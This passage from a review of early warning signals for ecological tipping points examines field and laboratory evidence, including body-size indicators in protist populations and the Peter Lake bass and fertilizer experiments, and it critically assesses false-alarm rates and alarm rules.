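No statistic worked in all four systems unless the fall in skewness counts as a success. It could count, because the expected direction of change depends on the system and the variable. But accepting a change in either direction as a warning gives skewness two ways to succeed by chance instead of one. The strong result for long-wavelength variation in the minnows fits the idea that movement smooths out only short-range differences, but minnows crowding into a few stretches of shore could produce the same pattern.

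In the seaweed, the statistics that rose either fell again or stopped rising once the canopy was gone, as theory predicts past a tipping point. A simpler possible explanation is that a mixture of canopy and turf varies most when both are common and becomes uniform when either takes over, so variance would rise and fall along the gradient even if recovery never slowed.

Recovery length succeeded in both the seaweed and the seagrass, and other field studies also support measuring recovery directly. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* used series of aerial photographs to time how long marsh plants took to regrow. Recovery took longer where flooding was more severe, and transplanted vegetation in Europe and North America confirmed this. In that study, these direct measurements were more informative than spatial variance or autocorrelation.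 On rocky shores, films of microscopic algae also recovered more slowly from small disturbances as the Pisa group exposed them to higher temperatures, but the indirect temporal indicators did not show this slowing.

The choice of variable matters in unmanipulated lakes. *Evaluation of temporal and spatial indicators of regime shifts in shallow lakes*, a thesis from Iowa State University, applied the indicators to shallow lakes already overloaded with nutrients. The spatial standard deviation of dissolved oxygen and pH missed a second bloom because other organisms besides algae also affected oxygen and pH. Managers also need to know how often spatial statistics raise true and false alarms compared with temporal ones, which *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* examines for algal blooms.

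## Adding body size and behaviour to counts of individuals

The number of animals in a population can hold steady while they are starving. An animal that gets less food usually loses weight before it dies, and in many species it also breeds less as it shrinks, so average body size may fall before numbers do. Sizes may also vary more, because strong competitors keep eating while weak ones get too little. Behaviour may change even sooner, since an animal can slow down long before it loses much weight.

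This reasoning does not depend on critical slowing down. A falling average body size suggests that individuals are under stress. Whether it also means that a tipping point is close depends on how much the stress affects births and deaths.

### A predator on shrinking rations

*Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) describes a test of the idea on *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator fed on another single-celled organism, *Paramecium caudatum*. Each population lived in 10 ml of liquid and received about 300 *Paramecium* a day, few enough for the predators to eat before the prey could multiply. From day 18, the researchers cut the ration steadily to zero over 20, 15 or 10 days, while a control group kept the full ration. Every day they removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the *Didinium* in it, measured their widths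 with an imaging device and discarded the sample.

Of the 60 populations, 11 controls and 26 on falling rations established themselves. All 26 died out. Clements and Ozgul placed the tipping point where a population's growth fell below replacement and stayed there, much as Drake and Griffen had done with water fleas. By this rule, only 16 of the 26 had crossed the tipping point, and so had one control. They dropped that control and the ten starved populations that had not clearly crossed, so the results come from 16 collapses and 10 controls.

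Counting error probably explains much of this confusion. At about five *Didinium* per millilitre, a tube holds 50 and a sample contains about five, give or take two by chance, which is an error of 42%. When only 20 are left in the tube, the sample contains about two and the error is 67%. This error raises the coefficient of variation as the population shrinks, as chance births and deaths do among the water fleas.

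Clements and Ozgul calculated seven indicators. Five came from the counts: two versions of autocorrelation, the return rate, the coefficient of variation and a ratio of slow to fast fluctuations. The other two were the mean and standard deviation of body width. They scored all 127 possible combinations, adding the indicators together as in Drake and Griffen's composite index, and compared each population only with its own past. They counted an alarm if the composite exceeded its running average by one or two standard deviations at any time in a 20-day record.

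With the alarm threshold at one standard deviation, warnings came up to 16 days before the tipping point, but more than half of the controls also triggered alarms. At two standard deviations, about one of the ten controls did, and the better composites detected up to 65% of the collapses (ten or eleven of 16), at best 11 days ahead. One false alarm in ten controls is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

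The length of the warning in generations is also unclear. Clements and Ozgul equate ten days with about 20 generations. Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of time series length and resolution*, give *Didinium* a generation time of about two days, which would make ten days about five generations.

### How much did size add?

The most robust composite combined the coefficient of variation with the mean and spread of body width. Clements and Ozgul picked it from the 127 candidates using the same populations they scored it on, so its score is probably too high. They call the result preliminary.

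They also report that 85% of the most reliable composites at two standard deviations included size. That is only about nine percentage points more than a random selection would give, because 96 of the 127 combinations, or 76%, include at least one of the two size measures. At one standard deviation the share was about 60%, lower than a random selection would give. Better evidence for size is that adding it reduced false alarms and increased detections at the stricter threshold.

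The composites could include average size but not average abundance, although both fall when food runs out. The experiment therefore does not establish that measuring widths gives an earlier or more reliable warning than tracking the decline in counts.

The alarm rule would also need to change for longer records. Clements and Ozgul point out that even a stable population's indicator will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. If each day carried an independent 2.3% chance of exceeding two standard deviations, as for normally distributed values, the chance of a false alarm would be 37% over 20 days and 90% over 100. Successive values of an indicator are correlated, so the real chance rises more slowly as the record gets longer.

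In a later experiment, *Effect of habitat quality and phenotypic variation*, Clements, Baruah and Ozgul warmed populations of another single-celled organism, *Askenasia volvox*, quickly, slowly or not at all, in habitats of two different qualities. Signals that included size were generally more reliable than those from abundance alone. In *Early warning indicators of population collapse in a seasonal environment*, Burant, Park and colleagues (2021) removed 10% or 20% of fruit flies' habitat per generation and measured the flies' body mass and activity. Adding these traits generally improved detection when the flies lost habitat in the breeding season. The indicators predicted collapse less well when the loss came in the non-breeding season.

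These experiments support the general approach across species and stressors. A strict test of the best-performing 2016 combination would apply the same three indicators and threshold, unchanged, to new populations. In *Weighted trait-abundance early warning signals better predict population collapse*, Clements, van de Pol and Ozgul improved accuracy by more than 60% in a small experimental system by giving size and abundance unequal weights. A strict test of their method would also require choosing the weights in advance.

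Outside the laboratory, in *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse*, Clements, Blanchard and colleagues found warning signals in both the numbers and the body sizes of whales hunted in the twentieth century. They consider the size data more reliable than the abundance estimates. But the study had no comparable unhunted stocks as controls, and hunters can lower the average size simply by taking the largest animals.

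### Short records and fast declines

A practical reason to measure size is that it might require less data. Arkilanian and colleagues simulated harvested populations and shortened the records by removing the oldest observations step by step. When harvesting increased quickly, variability and autocorrelation became useless in records shorter than about ten generations. When it increased moderately, the limit was closer to five. For Atlantic bluefin tuna, ten generations is 22 to 35 years of monitoring.

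Reducing sampling from four times per generation to once every two generations made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence that sparse sampling is harmless. Arkilanian and colleagues counted a miss whenever Kendall's tau was zero or negative, which would happen about half the time for an indicator with no information. Their miss rates ranged from about 40% to 61% across all the sampling intervals, so the indicators had little accuracy for sparser sampling to reduce.

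Arkilanian and colleagues then reanalysed the *Didinium* data. Signals from the counts rarely pointed to a collapse, even in the full records of 10 to 12.5 generations. Signals that included size rose in almost every case, however short the record, and so did size alone. A trend in average width is easier to detect in a short record than a trend in variance, because estimating each variance takes several observations. They used only the starved populations, so their analysis gives no false-alarm rate. The reanalysis is also not an independent test of the 2016 result.

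*Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* uses simulations to separate two opposing effects of the speed of decline on warning signals. When all records had the same length, faster declines gave stronger signals because the population changed more during the record. When each record ran until the collapse, slower declines usually gave stronger signals because they provided more data. The equal-length case resembles a manager's situation, because a manager's record runs from the start of monitoring to the present.

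The *Didinium* records all had the same length, yet the best composites scored about 0.7 under the slowest food cuts and 0.6 under the fastest. The score is the share of true alarms minus the share of false ones. This difference does not contradict the simulations, because one population changes the score by 0.2 among the five slow collapses and by 0.14 among the seven fast ones.

### Copper and flatworms

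Cerini's team compared gradual with sudden stress in 30 populations of *Paramecium caudatum*, which had a generation time of about 23 hours. Ten populations received a dose of copper sulphate that increased daily, starting at 5% of a lethal concentration. Another ten received five predatory flatworms each, all at once, and the last ten were controls. A camera on a robotic arm filmed each population for 12 seconds every three hours, and software measured the cells' speed, length and number. The researchers defined collapse as a fall below 10% of the population's earlier abundance.

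All ten copper populations collapsed. The researchers dated each change to the moment when the average trend separated from that of the controls:

| Change under copper | Generations after copper began | Range | Generations before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed falls | 3.18 | 2.8–3.4 | 2.16 |
| Length falls | 3.96 | 3.8–4.5 | 1.38 |
| Coefficient of variation of abundance rises | 4.21 | – | 1.13 |
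| Abundance falls | 4.83 | 4.3–5.0 | 0.51 |
| Collapse | 5.34 | – | 0 |

Slower swimming gave about one generation more warning than the coefficient of variation and 1.65 generations more than abundance. The *Didinium* experiment had no such comparison with plain counts.

The order of some changes is less certain than the table suggests. The rise in the coefficient of variation falls within the range for length, so these two changes may have come in either order. A second analysis looked for a bend in each population's record. It put the change in speed at 2.78 generations and the change in length at 3.12, with heavily overlapping ranges. Both came well before the fall in abundance, which this method put at 5.95 generations. The coefficient of variation was also at a disadvantage because the researchers computed it over a rolling window half as long as the record, whereas average speed needs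 no window.

The software often missed cells that were not moving, so if copper made some cells stop, the count would fall while they were still alive. That error would make abundance appear to fall too early, which would shorten the lead of the speed signal rather than create it. The researchers also checked the videos throughout the experiment and found that the counts closely matched the visible cells.

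When flatworms were the predators, *Paramecium* numbers fell first, diverging from the controls after 3.14 generations, and neither the cells' speed nor their length showed a clear trend. In earlier experiments, *Paramecium* had slowed down and become rounder when exposed to traces of these predators. The researchers suggest that in this experiment the flatworms killed too quickly, in too small a space, for the cells to respond.

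They conclude that the sequence suits gradual stress better than sudden stress. But copper and flatworms differ in how they kill as well as in their timing. Copper interferes with feeding, so it weakens a cell before killing it, whereas a flatworm can eat a healthy cell. To isolate the effect of speed, an experimenter would have to give some populations the full copper dose at once and add flatworms one at a time to others.

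### Measuring the stress or the distance to collapse

A trait may respond to the stressor whether or not the population is heading for collapse. Copper may slow *Paramecium* at any harmful dose, including one that the population could survive indefinitely. Slower swimming would then precede every copper-induced collapse, but it would also occur in many populations that never collapse. The 2025 experiment cannot show how often swimming slows without a collapse, because every population that received copper died out. The researchers also excluded two flatworm populations that survived and a control that collapsed for unknown reasons. They left out the survivors to avoid confusing changes before a collapse with adaptation, but a manager would have to tell the two apart. Under copper, average speed levelled off before abundance fell, which an observer could have mistaken for successful adaptation.

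In the *Didinium* experiment, body size may have reflected how fast the food declined. Suppose births per animal depend on food per animal. In a settled population, births balance deaths, so each animal must be getting just enough food to maintain that balance. If 50 *Didinium* receive 300 prey a day, each gets six. If the ration falls slowly to 240, the population settles at 40, and each animal still gets six. Each animal goes hungry only if the ration falls faster than the population can shrink, for example to 150 while all 50 are still alive. In this simplified picture, a slow enough decline leaves body size unchanged on the way to extinction. Consistent with this, the fastest food cuts produced the quickest changes in size.

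Extra deaths could even make the survivors larger. If someone removes more animals each day, the rest have to reproduce faster to replace them, which takes more food per animal. The population is then closer to extinction, but its members are better fed. A composite that treats shrinking body size as the danger sign would wrongly indicate that the risk had fallen.

Average size can also fall in a thriving population. In *Density-dependent body-size distributions reveal populations state relative to carrying capacity*, Qi, Deere and colleagues followed three populations of bulb mites as they grew under constant conditions with a fixed food supply. Average size fell until the populations reached about half their carrying capacity, and then rose. Much of the early fall came from a growing share of eggs, which are far smaller than juveniles and adults. The same average size therefore occurred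 at different densities, and distinguishing them required repeated measurements, preferably separated by life stage.

An experiment could separate the effect of the stressor from the effect of the distance to collapse by changing that distance in another way. One group of *Paramecium* populations would receive a moderate, constant dose of copper. Another would receive none, but the experimenter would remove enough cells each day to bring it closer to extinction than the copper group. The copper group will swim more slowly if speed depends on copper, whereas the thinned group will if speed depends on the distance to collapse. The experimenter would first have to find the removal rate at which populations die out, with and without copper, as Dai and colleagues did for diluted yeast. All the populations would also need time to settle before being measured.

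A trait that follows only the stressor could still be useful when nobody knows what is harming a population. If the cause is known, measuring it directly may give an earlier warning. In the 2025 experiment, copper was in the water from the first day of treatment, about three generations before the cells measurably slowed down.

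## Adding predators to Peter Lake

Between 2008 and 2011, ecologists added largemouth bass to Peter Lake until bass replaced small fish as the dominant fish. The minnow catches in the section on spatial signals came from this experiment. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues based their main test on the lake's algae, which respond strongly to changes in the food web and are easy to measure often.

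Neighbouring Paul Lake received no bass and served as the reference lake. *Understanding and anticipating change in aquatic ecosystems* (Batt, 2014) describes the two as one hourglass-shaped lake that an earthen dike split in the 1940s. Peter Lake now covers 2.7 hectares and Paul Lake 1.7. They have similar chemistry and the same weather, but their fish were very different. *Evidence of alternate attractors from a whole-ecosystem regime shift experiment* (Seekell, Cline and colleagues, 2013) notes that bass had dominated Paul Lake for at least 30 years. Small fish had dominated Peter Lake since 1991, after earlier experiments removed many of its bass. Paul Lake was therefore already in the state that the experimenters were trying to produce in Peter Lake.

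### From bass to algae

Bass and small fish can each maintain their own dominance in a lake. When small fish are abundant, they eat some young bass and compete with the rest for food, so few bass grow up. When adult bass are abundant, they keep small fish scarce, and more young bass survive. Adding enough adult bass to a lake full of small fish should therefore make bass dominant. Nobody knew how many would be enough, so the experimenters added a few at a time.

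Carpenter and colleagues expected a trophic cascade, in which a change among the top predators works its way down the food web. Bass eat small fish and frighten the rest into shelter near the shore. Small fish eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in open water, so larger zooplankton such as the water flea *Daphnia pulex* should become more common once the small fish have gone. These larger zooplankton graze heavily on algae, and the two populations should then rise and fall in cycles until the lake settles. The researchers expected the warning signals to appear during this unsettled period.

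Peter Lake had about 39 adult bass in early 2008. In May the experimenters added 1,200 golden shiners, a small fish, to keep the lake from changing too quickly to track with statistics. They added 12 adult bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and 15 more that July. Even if none had died, the lake would have had only 81 adults, while the smaller Paul Lake had between 200 and 330.

Most of the new predators hatched in Peter Lake itself. By 28 August 2009 it contained an estimated 1,281 young bass. Their numbers fell over the following year, but the survivors grew and began to eat small fish around mid-2010. By about 18 August 2010, day 230 of the year, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and algae.

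The zooplankton responded mainly in body size. The average length of *Daphnia* in Peter Lake increased from about 0.8 to 1 mm over the three years, with no change in Paul Lake. Total zooplankton mass fell during the summers of 2008 and 2009 and fluctuated in 2010. The young bass complicated the cascade in 2009 by eating zooplankton themselves, which temporarily favoured smaller species.

### Three summers of chlorophyll

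Every day in summer, the researchers filtered water from half a metre below the surface of each lake and measured its chlorophyll, the green pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. For each date they computed the variance, skewness, autocorrelation and return rate over the preceding 28 days. The return rate is 1 − b, where b is the slope of the line that predicts each day's chlorophyll from the previous day's. In the autoregressive model from the first section, b equals φ, so when the return rate is near zero it nearly equals the recovery rate λ. Carpenter and colleagues tried windows from 14 to 42 days. Windows longer than 21 days gave similar patterns, while shorter ones were noisy.

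Floating sensors also recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. From seven days of these readings at a time, the researchers computed a spectral ratio. They divided the variation slower than once a day by the variation between once every three hours and once every 15 minutes. Slower recovery should raise this ratio. These are the periods in which Carpenter and colleagues report signals in Peter Lake:

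| Statistic | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | – | high for most of the summer | high early in the summer |
| Return rate | – | near zero, 4 to 29 July | near zero until 25 July |
| Autocorrelation | – | near 1, about 29 June to 3 August | near 1 until about 29 July |
| Skewness | – | reached high values | cycled between low and high |
| Spectral ratio | high late in the summer | high for much of the summer | high in the first half |

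A long-standing difference between the lakes does not explain Peter Lake's higher variance. In weekly samples from 2005 to 2007, the coefficient of variation of chlorophyll was lower in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake every year (0.26 versus 0.37 in 2007, for example).

The five statistics amount to fewer than five independent confirmations. Return rate and autocorrelation measure nearly the same thing, as in the yeast experiments, and every statistic except the spectral ratio comes from the same daily samples. A summer of 110 sampling days also has room for only three 28-day windows that do not overlap.

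A regular cycle in chlorophyll could also produce a low return rate and high variance, even if the lake returned to its cycle quickly after any disturbance. If the cycle lasts 20 days, the slope b is cos(360°/20), or 0.95, and the return rate is 0.05, as if a disturbance took two weeks to halve. This is a serious possibility because Carpenter and colleagues had predicted cycles of grazers and algae, and chlorophyll in Peter Lake did oscillate strongly in 2009 and the first half of 2010.

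### Testing for nonlinearity

Shocks that carry over from day to day, or that arrive in bursts, can also produce the same warning signals in a lake with no tipping point. To check for this, Carpenter and colleagues fitted an autoregressive model to the daily chlorophyll, then a GARCH model, in which the variance depends on its own recent values. If such processes fully explained the record, the remaining errors would have no pattern.

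They tested the errors for a pattern with the Brock-Dechert-Scheinkman test, which checks whether similar short sequences recur more often than they would in random order. They joined the three summers into one series for each lake and compared the test result with those from 10,000 random shufflings. They rejected linear dynamics in Peter Lake (p = 0.011) but not in Paul Lake (p = 0.184).

This is weaker evidence of a difference between the lakes than it seems, because the two results would be only about one standard error apart if the p-values came from ordinary one-sided tests. Ordinary predator-prey cycles are also nonlinear, so a pattern in the errors need not come from a tipping point. The test can also respond to a change in conditions partway through a record, such as the addition of bass.

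Seekell and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of two stable states in four summers of minnow catches. They filtered the daily catches and plotted each one against the catch several days later. Before the first bass addition, the points stayed around one value. During the transition they traced loops, as they would if the fish population were cycling, and afterwards they settled around a value again. The nonlinearity test gave p-values below 0.05 at 21 of 24 settings. This shows that the result does not depend on the settings, but the 24 analyses are not independent evidence because they all used the same record.

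### Other statistics, other parts of the food web

Comparing a lake's variance with that of a reference lake does not establish how large a difference should count as a warning. Seekell, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Heteroskedasticity Forecasts Regime Shift in a Whole-Ecosystem Experiment*, used a statistic with a built-in threshold. Conditional heteroskedasticity means that large prediction errors cluster in time, as expected when a calm stretch of a record gives way to a volatile one. They predicted each day's value from the previous four, squared the prediction errors, and regressed each squared error on the one before. They did this in 50-day windows and counted a positive relationship with a p-value below 0.1 as a warning. With about 45 pairs of errors in a window, an r² of about 0.06 is enough for a warning.

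Chlorophyll in Peter Lake gave no warning in 2008, warnings for almost all of 2009 and the first half of 2010, and none after that. Chlorophyll in Paul Lake gave no warnings in four summers. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because four summers contain only about eight separate 50-day windows. If each window had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms in all eight would still be 43%.

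The minnow catches gave warnings earlier, in the second half of 2008 and most of 2009. They gave none in 2010, although the number of small fish did not match Paul Lake's until that August. A brief false alarm followed in 2011, when cold weather drove spawning sunfish off their nests. The minnow catches in Paul Lake produced two warnings at the start of 2010.

In June 2011 the experimenters added 32 more bass to make sure that a harsh winter would not undo the change. This was the largest single addition, yet chlorophyll showed no warning signal. The earlier chlorophyll signals were therefore not an automatic reaction to adding bass, although by 2011 few small fish remained to react.

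Zooplankton responded later than algae. In *Zooplankton provide early warnings of a regime shift*, Pace, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) weighed the zooplankton from both lakes daily and calculated variance and autocorrelation over 28-day windows. Both measures were similar in the two lakes in 2008, 2009 and 2011, but in 2010 Peter Lake's variance was much higher and its autocorrelation stayed near 1 for long periods. The first window of summer 2010 ended in mid-June, so if the shift was complete by 18 August, the warning came at most about two months ahead. Pace and colleagues describe the transition as still being completed in 2011, which would make the lead time longer.

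Batt tested whether automatic sensors could replace the daily sampling. He used direct readings of chlorophyll, acidity (pH) and dissolved oxygen, and also estimated three rates of lake metabolism from the oxygen record: photosynthesis, respiration, and the difference between them. To decide when a statistic had risen enough for an alarm, he compared how probable its value would be near a tipping point and far from one. The ratio of these probabilities, Λ, updates a running score R each day:

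new R = (1 + old R) × Λ

The alarm goes off when R reaches 10 million. This takes seven days if every day's value is ten times as probable near a tipping point as away from one, and 23 days if it is only twice as probable. When the values are less probable near a tipping point, R stays close to zero.

Most of the alarms from the direct readings came in 2009, more than a year before August 2010. Both the standard deviation and the autocorrelation of these readings gave alarms, though in different years for pH and oxygen. For chlorophyll, changing the threshold over 13 orders of magnitude moved the alarm by only a few days. Photosynthesis gave no alarm. The autocorrelation gave an alarm for respiration in 2008 and for the net rate in 2009, but the standard deviation gave no confirming alarm for either.

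Batt suggests that the rates did worse because they combine measurement errors from the sensors with errors from the model that converts oxygen readings into rates. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists find early warning indicators of major ecological change*, he recalls spending two and a half years on the data: "I calculated metabolism a thousand different ways." That persistence makes the failure of the rates more convincing. But it also means that he developed the analysis after the outcome was known, so nobody had to act on an alarm as it happened.

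### Early compared with what?

All these analyses date the warning from a shift that took two years. Seekell and colleagues report that minnow catches fell immediately after the first bass addition in July 2008, and that the transition began soon afterwards. Every reported signal came after that addition. The length of the warning depends on which event counts as the shift. Taking 4 July 2009, when the return rate of chlorophyll first came close to zero, as the date of the warning gives these results:

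| Event | Date | Timing of the chlorophyll warning |
|---|---|---|
| Small fish begin to decline | July 2008 | about a year late |
| Last bass addition before the lakes converge | 21 July 2009 | 17 days early |
| Food webs become similar | about 18 August 2010 | 13 months early |

The July 2009 date matters because the experimenters added no bass in 2010, and the lake completed its transition anyway. If the driver is the number of bass that people added, it had reached its decisive level by 21 July 2009. The spectral ratio and the minnow test both responded well before then, in late 2008. The variance of chlorophyll may also have risen before 4 July, but its first window of 2009 ended only in mid-June.

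The tipping point may have come later. Algae and zooplankton turn over much faster than bass, so for them the driver is predation pressure, whether or not the experimenters added the predators. That pressure kept rising as the young bass of 2009 grew up. Seekell (2016), in *Passing the point of no return*, places the tipping point in the third year, when adult bass could suppress the small fish well enough for young bass to mature. If so, the warning signals came up to a year and a half before it. But the 2013 analysis could not produce a threshold, so the data do not establish when the lake crossed it.

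If the lake was already cycling in 2009, as the minnow plots suggest, its original steady state had already lost its stability. The transition under way would then explain the high variance and autocorrelation without critical slowing down before a tipping point. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that "the precise mechanism of the nonlinear transitions is not known." They find this encouraging because it suggests that the indicators can work even when nobody knows what form the shift will take. But because the mechanism is unknown, the lake experiment cannot confirm the theory as directly as the yeast experiment did, in which researchers had measured the fold.

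They argue that a warning is useful only if it comes before the two food webs converge, as these warnings did, so the paper describes signals "during reorganization of the food web". Carpenter went further in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, saying that ecologists had shown such changes "can be foreseen" and that the early warning was clear.

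A warning is of practical use only if someone can still stop the change when it comes. Carpenter and colleagues cite models in which prompt action after a warning reverses some regime shifts but not others, and say they did not design their experiment to test this. Ending the bass additions on 4 July 2009 would have kept 15 adults out of the lake, but the other 27 were already there, along with a large brood of young bass that would soon be eating the small fish.

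## Stopping nutrient additions when the alarm fired

The bass experiment did not show whether a warning comes early enough to act on. In June 2015, a team led by Michael Pace tested this by fertilizing Peter Lake until warning statistics crossed limits fixed in advance, then stopping. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports that the algae quickly declined to about the level in Paul Lake, which received no nutrients. A third lake, which the team kept fertilizing, developed a large bloom.

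This is good evidence that cutting off nutrients can end a bloom. It is much weaker evidence that the statistics helped, because the team had no comparison lake where they stopped adding nutrients on a date chosen without the statistics.

### How a statistic becomes an alarm

The group's alarm rule is quickest detection, which *A new approach for rapid detection of nearby thresholds* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2014) presented as a way to monitor ecosystems. As in Batt's analysis of the bass data, each day's score R is (1 + the previous day's R) × Λ, and the alarm goes off when R passes a preset bound.

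Λ compares two bell curves for the day's value of a statistic, such as the standard deviation of chlorophyll over the past 28 days. One curve describes a lake that behaves like the reference lake, and the other a lake that has departed from it. According to Boettiger (2013), Batt gave both curves the same width, estimated from the reference lake. For an enrichment experiment before the 2015 test, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015), in *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, set the criterion at two standard deviations above the reference lake. Suppose, then, that the second curve is the first one shifted up by two standard deviations. If today's value is z standard deviations above the reference average, dividing the height of the second curve by that of the first gives:

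Λ = exp(2z − 2)

At z = 1, halfway between the two averages, Λ is 1 and the evidence favours neither. Here is an invented run of nine days, starting from R = 0:

| Day | z | Λ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 19 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 20 | 396 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 55 | 435,000 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 55 | 24 million |

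The single high value on day 3 has little effect, but five high values in a row raise R steeply. The alarm goes off on day 7 with a bound of 1,000 and on day 9 with Batt's bound of 10 million, so the exact bound matters little once R has clearly risen.

Boettiger wondered why the formula involves a sum, since one normally combines independent evidence by multiplying. Writing out the score for day 3 gives the answer:

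R = Λ₃ + Λ₂Λ₃ + Λ₁Λ₂Λ₃

Each term is a product that measures the evidence for a change that began on a particular day. Adding the terms accounts for not knowing which day it was. With a single running product, a long calm spell would also hide a later change. After thirty days at z = 0, the product would have shrunk to about 10⁻²⁶, and it would take another thirty days at z = 2 to return to 1.

If the daily values were independent and the reference curve correct, a bound of 10 million would give a false alarm less than once in 10 million days on average, or about 27,000 years. But successive 28-day windows share 27 days of data, so one storm can keep a statistic high for weeks. If the storm holds z at 2.5, R passes 10 million on the sixth day. The bound therefore doesn't give the real false-alarm rate. That has to be measured in lakes that nobody is pushing towards a bloom, as *Evaluating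 the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* later did.

Boettiger also objected that the method looks for a sudden jump between two constant levels, whereas theory predicts that the standard deviation climbs gradually. The method can still raise an alarm, because a gradual rise eventually looks more like a jump than like no change, but the probabilities it assumes are wrong. He was more troubled that the reference lake in the bass experiment was already in the state towards which Peter Lake was moving. A lake's fluctuations in its final state do not show how much it fluctuated before its stability began to fall. This objection does not apply to the nutrient experiments, in which unfertilized Paul Lake resembled Peter Lake's initial state.

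The choice of reference lake still affects the alarm. If the statistic varies half as much in one candidate lake as in another with the same average, using the steadier lake doubles z, which can turn neutral evidence (z = 1, Λ = 1) into evidence of change (z = 2, Λ = 7.4). *USING THE THEORY OF ALTERNATE STATES IN ECOSYSTEMS* describes a 2023 trial on three Ohio lakes, each a candidate reference. East Twin Lake had the lowest and steadiest pigment levels. With East Twin as the reference, the alarm fired for West Twin Lake before each of its two blooms peaked.

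### Twenty-eight days of fertilizer

*Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) reports that from about 1 June 2015, the team added 3.0 mg of phosphorus and 20.3 mg of nitrogen per square metre of Peter Lake each day, in proportions that favour cyanobacteria. The added phosphorus was ten times the natural inflow, but only about 81 grams a day for the whole lake. The team stopped the additions on 30 June, after 28 days. By then the lake had received about 2.3 kg of phosphorus, enough to double the lake's usual spring phosphorus concentration if it had all stayed in the water.

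The team tracked the standard deviation and autocorrelation of dissolved oxygen and of two algal pigments, chlorophyll and phycocyanin, the second of which is characteristic of cyanobacteria. They used quickest detection to compare these statistics with those from Paul Lake. Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown, was fertilized continuously.

Samarrai (2017), in *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, quotes Pace as saying that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. But a bloom had already begun in Peter Lake when the nutrient additions stopped, and stopping them reversed it, as the paper's title indicates. Surface chlorophyll averaged 15.6 mg per cubic metre during the additions, compared with roughly 2 to 10 in summers without them. Pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH all fell rapidly after the additions stopped. The falls in oxygen and pH support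 the conclusion that the algae died back, because photosynthesis raises both.

### What a halt does without an alarm

Algae need phosphorus, so a fertilized lake should clear after the fertilizer stops, whatever prompted the decision. Researchers divided a Canadian lake in half. Macmillan's *Adding phosphorus to half of a lake*, a textbook figure, shows that algal production rose strongly in the half that received phosphorus along with carbon and nitrogen. When the phosphorus additions stopped in 1980, without any alarm prompting the change, production fell to about the level of an untreated lake.

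Peter Lake's own history supports the same conclusion. Pace and colleagues fitted a simple model to 208 weekly observations, many of them from summers without fertilizer. In the model, the logarithm of surface chlorophyll keeps 79.5% of its deviation from normal from one week to the next, and each milligram of phosphorus added per day raises the logarithm by 0.077 each week. Four weeks at 3 mg a day would roughly double the chlorophyll. If the additions then stopped, chlorophyll would be 40% above normal after three more weeks and 19% above normal after six. If they continued for twelve weeks in all, it would reach almost three times the normal level.

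The model contains no tipping point, yet it predicts both the decline after nutrient additions stop and the larger bloom when they continue. It is based on data that include 2015, so its predictions for that year are not independent, and it describes average behaviour. Still, ordinary fertilization would produce the contrast seen between the lakes in 2015.

Blooms can also end while a lake is still rich in nutrients. *Evaluating Temporal and Spatial Early Warning Statistics of Algal Blooms*, by Buelo, Pace and colleagues, describes a later fertilization experiment in which a large bloom crashed and a smaller one followed. If Peter Lake's algae were already due for such a crash in early July 2015, some of the decline attributed to the halt would have happened anyway. The algae's quick return to the level of Paul Lake makes the halt the more likely cause, but one trial cannot rule out a coincidence.

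### Tuesday Lake as a stand-in

To credit the halt, one has to know what Peter Lake would have done if the additions had continued. Tuesday Lake is the obvious stand-in, but its darker water lets less light through to the algae. In the weekly model for Peter Lake, darkening the water by one unit of light absorption per metre eventually cuts surface chlorophyll by 55%. (The immediate effect on the logarithm is −0.164. Because 79.5% of each week's deviation carries over, this builds up to −0.164/0.205 = −0.8, and exp(−0.8) is 0.45.)

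This difference strengthens the team's case, because if a dark lake bloomed under continued fertilization, a clearer one probably would have too. But Tuesday Lake did not respond consistently to fertilization. In the earlier enrichment experiment, Carpenter and colleagues fertilized both lakes at 3 mg of phosphorus a day. Peter Lake had a cyanobacterial bloom after 70 days. Chlorophyll increased in Tuesday Lake, but it did not have a cyanobacterial bloom.

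That summer in Tuesday Lake also shows how misleading a halt can be. The autocorrelation rose significantly about 14 days after fertilization began, but the standard deviation did not until day 80. Carpenter and colleagues counted this as a correct forecast of no bloom because they interpreted the two statistics together. If they had acted on autocorrelation alone, they would have stopped the nutrients in mid-June. No cyanobacterial bloom would have followed, and the halt would have seemed to work even though there was no bloom to prevent.

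Other summers in Peter Lake are a better guide, since they involve the same basin and nearly the same dose. With additions of 3.1 to 3.4 mg a day for most of the summer, chlorophyll averaged 20, 44 and 47 mg per cubic metre in 1993, 1997 and 2002. In 2014, at exactly the 2015 rate, chlorophyll was well below the level expected from the dose, and in 2013, when the team raised the dose in weekly steps, there was no bloom. Pace and colleagues consider the unusually dark water in both years a possible reason. Without the halt, the lake would therefore probably have bloomed in 2015, but this is not certain.

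The Midwest Climate Adaptation Science Center's *A Case of the Blues* describes how researchers dyed Peter Lake blue in the summer of 2024 to reduce the light in the water. The lake still bloomed after they added fertilizer. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison summary, the team suspects rain kept flushing out the dye, so the experiment did not settle how much water colour matters.

### Separating the alarm from the halt

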